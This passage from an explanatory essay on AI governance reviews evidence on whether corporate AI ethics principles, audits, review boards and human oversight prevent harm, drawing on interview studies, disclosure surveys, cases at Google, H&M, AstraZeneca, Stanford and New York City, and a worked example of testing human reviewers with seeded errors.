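Selection can also hide failures. Herzberg's death was certain to attract attention, but a patient who complains and then pays a $350 bill leaves little trace. Van Terheyden's persistence and medical training helped make his case visible. Investigated cases may therefore overstate how often review fails dramatically and understate how often it fails in small ways.

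The investigations are better evidence about causes. They show that a company can remove a second operator while the remaining operators are watching their phones, and that doctors can sign decisions in batches where the law requires a doctor's review. An organisation that does either has good reason to expect trouble, though nobody can say how likely it is.

New reporting rules may supply some of the missing figures. Since June 2026, for example, Maryland has required insurers to report their adverse decisions every quarter, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a significant rise. But the number of denials doesn't show how many were wrong. To estimate that, a regulator could take a random sample of signed denials, including those nobody appealed, and have outside doctors review the full medical records, as one did in van Terheyden's case.

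## What people inside organisations report about principles

Official investigators usually arrive after the harm is done, but interviewers can ask staff about the obstacles they face when they try to apply a company's principles before launch. In the loan example, these staff would test the bank's system against its fairness policy and ask a manager to delay the launch if it failed.

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with "ethics owners", the people technology companies make responsible for ethics across the business. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draw on interviews with people doing similar work. *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2021) covers organisations that use AI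 in their ordinary business, including a Dutch municipality, German health insurers and a large farming company.

| Study | People interviewed | When | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and colleagues | 42 | June to December 2018 | Ten case studies in Europe |
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | 2019 or earlier | Companies with more than 1,000 staff and a large presence in California |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | Late 2019 | 19 organisations, mostly in the United States |
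| Ali and colleagues | 25 | 2022 | Mainly technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 staff or more |

### Launch deadlines

Few of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed met open hostility. Engineers and product managers mostly liked the idea of responsible AI and offered to help. Problems arose when the ethics staff's advice threatened a launch date. Senior managers set these dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money for any extra work, such as collecting better data.

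Product teams also tended to ask for advice late, often after they had trained the model. If the bank's developers learn a week before launch that their data include too few self-employed borrowers, they have to retrain the model and miss the date, when they could have added more of these borrowers while they were still collecting records. One interviewee thought that consulting ethics staff early would prevent most of the resentment, and several wanted senior managers to require it.

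Some staff got round the problem by changing how they talked. One told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Metcalf and colleagues heard the same argument from ethics owners. The argument works in the carpenter's case, because a bank that wrongly refuses her loses a good customer. It would have been much less useful at Cigna, where quick denials saved the company money. It also fails when the best advice is not to use AI at all, as several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said it sometimes was.

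### What companies measure

Technology companies judge employees largely by numbers such as revenue, launches and clicks. At the meetings of ethics owners that Metcalf and colleagues attended, people nearly always discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual performance reviews. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said one of their biggest difficulties was having no adequate measure of what their work achieved. Some thought misleading measures were more dangerous than having none.

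An intern at a company that depended on user engagement told Ali and colleagues that his team wanted to slow down some features to make them safer. To persuade managers, the team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the features alone than by slowing them down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

Even a sensible delay can look like a waste. Suppose a product has a 5% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a delay costing $200,000 would remove the risk. The expected harm is $500,000, so the company should delay. But in 19 cases out of 20, nothing would have gone wrong without the delay. The manager sees the $200,000 in the quarterly accounts but not any accident the delay prevented, so an employee who gives good advice will usually seem to have been too cautious.

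Product teams also wanted numbers. When ethics staff recommended software that compares a model's performance across demographic groups, engineers asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often nobody could answer. The question was reasonable, and it illustrates the argument made by critics of principles that a commitment to fairness leaves the hard choice to someone else. Several interviewees hoped regulators would set clearer standards, though some feared crude rules, such as one forcing every platform to collect demographic data about its users.

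### Persuasion instead of authority

Most ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study had no power to require a change before launch, so they relied on persuasion. One tried to find out who had the most influence on each team, then made sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Another said she had to contact engineers often enough to get the work done but not so often that she annoyed them.

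As a result, ethics staff worked closely with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or irritated. If indifferent teams also build riskier products, the teams that most need help are less likely to get it. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and such problems rarely surfaced. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

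Frequent reorganisations make persuasion harder. The intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had already tried. When colleagues move, an employee who depends on their goodwill has to start again, while one with formal authority to review products can still use it.

Of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 volunteered time for this work outside their official role, and 14 worked alone. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. Some volunteers had trouble getting credit for their work in performance reviews.

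Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where several groups proposed a veto over AI systems that business considerations could not override. A few companies have moved in that direction. A small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described compulsory impact assessments at the start of a project, with a committee that had to approve sensitive uses. Most of these interviewees liked the arrangement, but that doesn't show that the committees made good decisions.

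### The risk of speaking up

Staff without authority can still object loudly, but they may suffer for it. One man who had started his company's ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have to tell everyone to stop, with no protection if managers took it badly. Another interviewee said that calling for more caution was risky because the company's process didn't provide for it.

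Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who may feel obliged to speak up because they have experienced discrimination. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. People at other companies seem to have learned from the case to be careful.

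Rakova and colleagues noticed signs of stress in some interviews, and some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020. People change jobs for many reasons, so the departures alone are weak evidence of stress. But they would disrupt work that depends on personal relationships, much as a reorganisation does.

Codes of ethics can add to the personal risk. Metcalf and colleagues found that companies often trusted talented, well-meaning engineers to make the right decision, and gave them checklists and statements of principle. When something goes wrong, the company can blame an individual's judgment. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the person taking the blame helped build the system rather than supervising it.

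### Law and publicity

The organisations in Stahl and colleagues' study were well aware of the debate about AI ethics but took only a few of the measures researchers recommend. They concentrated on protecting personal data, for instance by encrypting it or removing names. Interviewees rarely mentioned using their existing risk management systems, and hardly anyone mentioned human rights.

The law probably explains much of this pattern. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, a month before the interviews began, so privacy was the ethical issue with new rules and large fines. Stahl and colleagues note that the organisations paid most attention to problems that were regulated or easy to recognise. In the American interviews, bad publicity was the most common prompt for action. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees got managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica found out.

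A company that acts mainly to avoid scandal may neglect harms that attract little press coverage. Metcalf and colleagues worry that technology companies copy each other's responses to public disasters and so share the same blind spots. These companies could easily overlook thousands of small wrongful refusals like the carpenter's.

### How far to trust these accounts

The three studies of technology companies agree closely on the obstacles, which are therefore probably real and fairly common in such firms. But the researchers found many interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, so some may have known each other and shared the same explanations. Ethics staff also have an interest in attributing failure to their lack of power. Product managers might say instead that the advice was vague or wrong, but few who did no ethics work took part.

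Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Fear or legal restrictions may have kept out people with the worst stories, or the sample may overrepresent people eager to air grievances. Stahl and colleagues suspect that their sample was unusually interested in ethics. If so, ordinary organisations probably do less about it.

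Interviews are much weaker evidence about how much harm principles have prevented. Employees who persuade a team to drop a feature can't know whether it would have hurt anyone, and those who fail to persuade the team may have been wrong about the danger. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so outsiders can't easily judge these cases either. Principles could therefore have prevented more harm than the public record suggests.

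### How many companies report acting on principles

More technology companies are publishing AI principles. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) tracks 200 of the most influential. Of these, 33 had published principles in 2021, 52 in 2023 and 71 in 2024. The number with an AI ethics committee or similar body rose from 19 to 41 in a year. The share of published principles that mention human rights fell from 60% to 53%, but the number that mention them rose because many more companies had principles.

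Part of the increase may have come from investors pressing companies to publish. Of 44 companies they approached from 2022, 19 published their first principles within about a year and a half. Some of the companies said the pressure influenced whether or when they published, but others might have published anyway. Investors have had less success learning what companies do with their principles, and the Alliance reports that details of implementation "remain elusive".

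The largest survey covers many industries. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) examined 2,972 mostly large companies around the world:

| What the company reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Any assessment of AI's impact | 28% |
| A policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |

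Companies mentioned policies, committees and high-level oversight more often than the practical controls that might put them into effect. Only 7% of the companies that assessed AI's impact reported assessing its effect on human rights, which is about 2% of the whole sample.

These figures measure what companies disclose. A language model searched their public documents and recorded only what they stated explicitly. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. The share of companies with a human oversight policy could be well above 12.4%, because unpublished policies would not be counted. But a company that ignored its published policy would still count as having one, so the share whose policy helps a reviewer catch mistakes could be well below 12.4%.

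Executives give a much more positive account. When the consultancy EY asked senior leaders which of ten responsible-AI measures their companies had adopted, they reported seven on average. Some of these measures may exist but be unpublished, and the two surveys covered different companies. But executives have a reason to make their companies look responsible, and many are too senior to see what happens when an ethics employee asks for a delay.

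The disclosure data also suggest that law has more influence than voluntary codes. About 13% of companies said they followed a formal framework for governing AI, though the report gives 28.7% in one place, which conflicts with its other figures. Of the companies that named a framework, 53% cited the EU AI Act, and only 12% cited the voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Nearly half of the companies that cited the Act operated outside the EU. Many of these may have to comply because they sell in Europe, but that would still be an effect of law.

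### Google's principles under pressure

In 2017 Google began helping the US Department of Defense to analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. Several thousand employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. On 1 June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Six days later it published its AI principles, which listed four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google was already drafting the principles when it made the decision, but the protest is a more likely cause than the unpublished principles.

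That October, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. The missing certifications would have been a serious obstacle even without the principles. In December 2022, with the pledge on weapons still in place, Google won a share of the contract that replaced JEDI. Four companies shared it, which may have let Google be more selective about the work it took.

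The outside advisory council that Munn criticises as powerless lasted nine days. Google announced it on 26 March 2019, with eight members. More than 2,000 employees soon signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying that it could not work as intended in the current environment and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions. Like Maven, the council's collapse suggests that organised staff could change the company's plans when individual ethics employees often could not. It is poor evidence about whether outside advice improves products, because the council did not last long enough to give any.

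In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. In a blog post explaining the new principles, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that AI was now a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that countries were competing to lead in AI as geopolitics grew more complicated. They argued that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

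A pragmatist could accept a change of principle after almost seven years of experience, but Dewey's method would require Google to examine what the ban had prevented and what its drawbacks had been. Google's blog post covered neither. The change shows how little a voluntary pledge binds a company, since Google could withdraw this one without anyone else's consent. It doesn't prove that Google stopped caring about ethics, because reasonable people disagree about whether a company should help democracies build weapons. The new text replaces an outright ban with a promise of human oversight, so it depends on reviewers being able to prevent harm.

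### When a principle stopped a product

Google's principles did stop some business. Reuters reported in September 2021 that a financial firm had asked Google's cloud division to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers reviewed the proposal in 2020 and voted unanimously against it, fearing that a system trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination. The committee had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, and it ruled out all deals involving creditworthiness until someone resolved the problem.

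This is better evidence for principles than the Pentagon contracts are, because Google gave up a potentially lucrative market even though there had been no public protest about the deal. The committee also had the authority to turn a deal down, which most of the ethics staff in the interviews lacked. The principle may have guided its members, but without that authority they could only have given advice.

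Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the decision protected any borrowers. The firm may have bought a system from a less cautious supplier or kept its existing method. If that method was harsher on self-employed people than Google's system would have been, the refusal left applicants like the carpenter worse off.

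## Evaluations of ethics procedures inside organisations

Most ethics procedures have less power than Google's committee, which could turn down a lending deal. Staff discuss a product, document it or answer an auditor's questions, and managers then decide what to do about any problems. Researchers have described several of these procedures in detail but know much less about whether they prevent harm.

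### Checklists and debates at H&M

The Swedish fashion retailer H&M Group set up a responsible-AI team in 2018. According to UNICEF's *H&M Group case study*, the company expects everyone who builds an AI product to go through a checklist of 30 questions with a specialist from this team. One question is whether the developers have discussed how the product would affect vulnerable groups. The developers then plan how to reduce any risks they find, and the specialists review the product periodically after launch. H&M Group's *Meet Linda Leopold, Head of AI Policy* explains that most of the questions are open-ended because the company wants people to discuss them rather than just tick boxes.

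H&M also runs an Ethical AI Debate Club, where people argue for or against fictional products. In one case, customers, many of them teenagers, start telling Mauricio, a voice assistant that sells clothes, about their romances and personal habits. The debaters must decide whether to use Mauricio to increase sales or shut it down. In another case, a shop uses facial recognition to track customers' moods and adjusts the music and lighting without telling them. H&M Group presents the club as practice on imaginary problems before people face real ones. Its wider training also uses concrete business examples and teaches staff what to ask, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Ethics Strategy Lessons From H&M Group*.

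The experiment by McNamara and colleagues weakly suggested that knowing about a real case helps more than having a code of ethics. The published accounts of H&M's programme contain no figures on products that teams changed or dropped, or on harm to customers. The one definite result UNICEF reports is that staff added a question about children after noticing that the checklist didn't mention them. A pragmatist would welcome a procedure that people revise as they learn, but a better checklist doesn't guarantee better products. H&M could run a simple test of its debates by holding one for half of its teams, giving every team a proposal with known flaws, and comparing how many flaws each half found.

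### An audit at AstraZeneca

In ethics-based auditing, auditors check whether an organisation's past or present conduct is consistent with ethical principles. In late 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca hired outside auditors to check its conduct against its own AI principles. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the process for 12 months, sitting in on weekly meetings and interviewing 18 people.

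AstraZeneca's board had published the principles a year earlier. Staff then turned each one into more specific commitments, such as trying to use inclusive datasets under the fairness principle. Staff had trouble agreeing which systems counted as AI, so they listed examples instead of writing a definition. The rules covered an automated test that sorted patients into different arms of a clinical trial, but not a routine statistical test in a data analysis. The company classed each system as low, medium or high risk, and a new internal board reviewed the high-risk uses. Finally, the auditors examined the company's overall arrangements and studied selected projects in depth. They read documents and asked open-ended questions, such as what evidence staff could use to decide whether a system was fair.

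The audit of AstraZeneca lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. About four full-time staff had also spent 2020 and 2021 putting the company's principles into practice. The auditors found that staff in some parts of the company still hadn't heard of the specific commitments. They couldn't check how suppliers had trained the systems AstraZeneca bought, and one employee had asked a partner for its data without success. If a company can apply its principles only to systems it builds itself, managers can avoid the principles by buying riskier systems instead of building them. The approaching audit did prompt managers to discuss the principles with their teams.

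But the auditors didn't test any AI systems or review any code, datasets or outputs, and one employee couldn't see what the exercise had to do with AI. In the loan example, auditors working this way would check whether the bank had a procedure for comparing refusals across types of employment and whether staff followed it, but they wouldn't run the carpenter's application through the system. AstraZeneca also had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to select projects and could easily have missed the worst ones.

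Mökander and Floridi acknowledge most of these limits. They did not try to measure how the audit affected the behaviour of AI systems, and they disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. In his thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), Mökander concludes that such audits have significant limitations but can help organisations identify and mitigate some ethical risks. The AstraZeneca case is good evidence that auditors can identify weaknesses in how a company manages AI, but much weaker evidence that they reduce harm.

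Success is hard to measure, partly because staff may work to improve whatever number the company chooses. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024), written with AstraZeneca staff, suggests that performance indicators should mainly be used to start debates that improve design. That may be a good use for them, but the company would still have to count errors to find out whether its designs had improved.

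### Ethics as a Service

A company that writes its own ethical standards can make them too easy to meet, while an outsider may write standards that don't suit the product. In *Ethics as a Service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) propose dividing the work between an independent board and the company's staff. They borrow the idea from cloud computing, where a provider can run the platform while customers build software on it.

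The board would draw up an ethical code with the people whom the company's systems affect. It would also set out a process in which teams ask whether they are planning the right system, then whether they are building it properly, and after launch whether it still works as it should. The process would include a way to shut down any system that broke the code. The board would supply suitable tools and audit the company regularly. Staff would decide what each principle meant for their product, choose and use the tools, and publish a record of who made each decision and why.

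The bank's board might require a fairness test at every stage. Staff would then have to choose whether to compare false positive rates, miss rates or precision, and defend that choice in public. This would be better than using a project template whose designer makes the choice without anyone noticing.

Morley and colleagues admit that nobody knows yet whether the arrangement works. In 2021 Digital Catapult, a British organisation that works with start-ups, was testing part of it with an ethics framework, consultations and an independent board. Morley and colleagues hoped to learn from such pilots how to choose the board's members, whether to pay them, and whether they should audit a process they had designed. They also left open who should decide to stop developing a harmful system. The interviews with ethics staff suggest that this is the most important gap in the proposal, because they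 often lacked the authority to require changes. Morley and colleagues also warn that ethics tools can do harm by giving people a false sense of security.

### Stanford's condition for funding

Stanford University makes some AI research grants depend on an Ethics and Society Review, which gives its ethics reviewers more influence. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) designed and ran the review, and describe its first year in *ESR*.

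Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal describing the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They also explain how researchers in their field should reduce those risks and how their own design does so. The organisers added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The funding programme first judges the proposals on merit and picks those it wants to support. At least two academics from different fields then comment on each of these and rate how concerned they are from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond, sometimes more than once. The programme releases the money only after this process. The panel can recommend rejecting a proposal, but the programme makes the final decision.

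In one case, six academics wanted to develop AI tutors for schools. The panel pointed out that software designed to keep students engaged might concentrate on the students most likely to stay and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers promised to involve experts in educational equity and to test the tutors with diverse groups. The panel accepted a weaker commitment from a team developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. The team promised to explain the sensors' privacy protections in every paper, but an employer who buys the technology could ignore those protections.

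In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large ones and on 10 of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the smaller proposals, panellists raised a risk that the applicants hadn't mentioned. This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey because it shows that the reviewers contributed something new.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. All of them were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. *Ethics and society review*, the published version, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for that share. Of 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a specific change, though six more were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work. One engineer said the team might reorganise its whole project around privacy.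 Another researcher complained that the panel raised ethical issues but didn't help the team decide whether the benefits outweighed them.

Bernstein and colleagues did not record what researchers thought or planned before the review, so they can't tell how many changes would have happened anyway. A few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review, which may have made the results look better. Most respondents (73%) also thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely, which helps the researchers but may not help the people the technology affects.

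The panel's support for all 41 proposals could mean that it helped researchers fix the problems or that it was too lenient. Stanford could find out more by asking outside experts to rate the original and revised proposals without knowing which was which. Later it could check whether researchers had kept their promises.

The procedure has at least proved practical. *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws on five years of running it, and Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. The procedure is probably practical partly because researchers get the panel's comments while they can still easily change their plans, whereas product teams often consult ethics staff after they have trained the model.

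### New York's hiring audits

New York City also made a procedure compulsory, with much worse results. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for race and gender bias. Employers must also publish the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city can fine employers $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

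For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 of them (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The other 373 did not necessarily break the law by not publishing an audit. Some may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one they use. Their websites don't show whether they had one of these reasons or were ignoring the law.

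Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits for hiring software. Candidates who don't know that software rejected them are also unlikely to complain that it wasn't audited.

The city didn't make up for this with its own checks. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and the city promised improvements (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

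At Stanford, applicants who skip the ethics statement don't get the grant, so the funder notices every omission. New York employers don't need approval before they use a hiring tool, so the city can miss omissions. It could detect more by making every large employer declare each year which tools it uses, or that it uses none. But even full compliance might not prevent much discrimination, because the law only requires employers to audit their tools, publish the results and notify candidates. An employer could publish a bad result and keep using the tool unless another law stopped it.

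### Tests that can stop a release

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests its models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people to make biological weapons. If a model crosses the "High" threshold, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing it. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises senior managers, who make the decision.

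Under this procedure, OpenAI tests the AI system itself, which AstraZeneca's auditors didn't do. But OpenAI also sets the standard and judges the results, and its framework lets it relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The amount of harm such a rule prevents is also hard to measure, because nobody sees what a withheld model would have done.

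Outside testers could make it harder for a company to judge its own systems too leniently. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had voluntarily committed to internal and external security testing of their AI systems before release. The commitments set no common pass mark and gave outside testers no power to delay a release.

AstraZeneca's experience suggests that outsiders also need access to the models, because those who read only documents learn little about a company's systems. New York's experience suggests that someone outside the companies needs to check whether they run the tests.

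### Testing reviewers before relying on them

An organisation that plans to rely on human review can test it first, and Green would require public agencies to do so. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for AI agents in drug development that AstraZeneca staff helped to write. It recommends assessing a system's risk before taking human review into account. The organisation should then test the review as part of the whole workflow, because the final answer can look plausible even when the human check is ineffective.

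Suppose the bank in the loan example has 12 clerks and wants to know how many wrong refusals they catch. Over a month, it mixes 60 test files containing wrong refusals, five per clerk, with about 3,000 real files. It bases the errors on mistakes that earlier audits and appeals uncovered, and removes each test file before a letter goes out. The clerks know that the bank runs such tests but not which files are tests.

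The clerks catch 42 of the 60 errors, or 70%. A different set of 60 would probably have given a slightly different result. If p is the observed catch rate, n the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96, a standard formula for the 95% confidence interval, known as Wilson's, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

This gives a range of about 57% to 80%. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because one clerk's five answers are likely to be similar.

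The bank should choose the catch rate it requires before it sees the result. Otherwise, managers who want to launch may decide that whatever the clerks achieved is good enough. The break-even rule gives a minimum. If the clerks wrongly override 2% of correct refusals, the decision depends on how often the system is wrong:

| Share of recommended refusals that are wrong | Catch rate needed to break even | What to decide after 42 catches out of 60 |
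|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | Review removes more errors than it adds, so keep it |
| 3% | 65% | The result is unclear, so don't rely on review yet |
| 2% | 98% | Review adds errors, so don't have clerks check every refusal |

In the unclear case, the bank should keep its existing lending method while it runs a larger test. If the catch rate stayed at 70%, the bank would need about 320 seeded errors in all to show that the true rate was above 65%. It should fix that number in advance, because managers who keep testing until the clerks pass will eventually get a pass by chance.

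The bank also needs to measure the false override rate precisely. If it audits 300 correct refusals and finds that clerks wrongly overrode 6, the rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. If the true rate is 4.3%, the catch rate needed in the first row rises from 38% to 82%, and the clerks no longer pass. The bank therefore needs to audit far more correct refusals than planted errors.

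Breaking even is also a low standard. If the system recommends 10,000 refusals a year and 5% are wrong, clerks who catch 70% of the errors still let through 150 wrongful refusals. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the true number could be from about 100 to 210. A named executive outside the lending department, such as the chief risk officer, could decide whether this is acceptable if she had the power to delay the launch. The decision shouldn't be left to the clerks, whose work the bank is testing, or to the lending manager, who may have a target to meet. An outside board like the one Morley and colleagues propose could set the required catch rate beforehand and see the full results.

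The executive should also look at which errors the clerks missed. Suppose 30 of the 60 files mixed up two applicants, and the clerks caught 28 of them. The other 30 involved irregular incomes like the carpenter's, and the clerks caught only 14. The overall catch rate would be 70%, but the rate for people like her would be 47%. The executive could launch the system for salaried applicants and have staff assess self-employed ones without it until the developers had improved it.

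The bank should repeat the test whenever it changes the model (even to a more accurate one), the screen, the workload or many of the staff. It should also retest on fixed dates, perhaps after three months and then twice a year, because reviewers can become less attentive, as Anthropic's paid testers did within one session. If a retest does not show that the clerks meet the required rate, the executive should suspend the system's refusals until they do.

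### Measuring harm

Even a good seeded-error test covers only one safeguard and only the kinds of error the bank already knows how to imitate. Evaluations of wider ethics procedures have mostly measured whether people took part, liked the procedure or thought it had influenced them. These are easy to measure soon after a procedure starts, but harm may take years to appear, often among people who have no contact with the evaluators.

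To find out whether a procedure reduces harm, researchers would need to compare similar AI projects with and without it. They could choose at random which projects go through the procedure now and which a year later, so that every team eventually takes part. Assessors who don't know which group a project is in would count the errors in a sample of each system's decisions and judge how serious they were. They should also record delays and useful products that companies abandoned, because a procedure that blocked every project would also prevent harm.

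For lending, the assessors would also need to know which refused applicants would have repaid. To find out, the bank could lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. Some of them would struggle to repay, so the bank would have to keep the loans small and forgive the debts of those who couldn't pay.

In such a trial, the assessors would need to check about 6,700 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 5% to 4%. In practice they would need more, from many systems, because decisions by the same system tend to be wrong in the same ways. Few companies build enough AI systems to run the trial alone, so a regulator or trade association would probably have to organise it across many companies.
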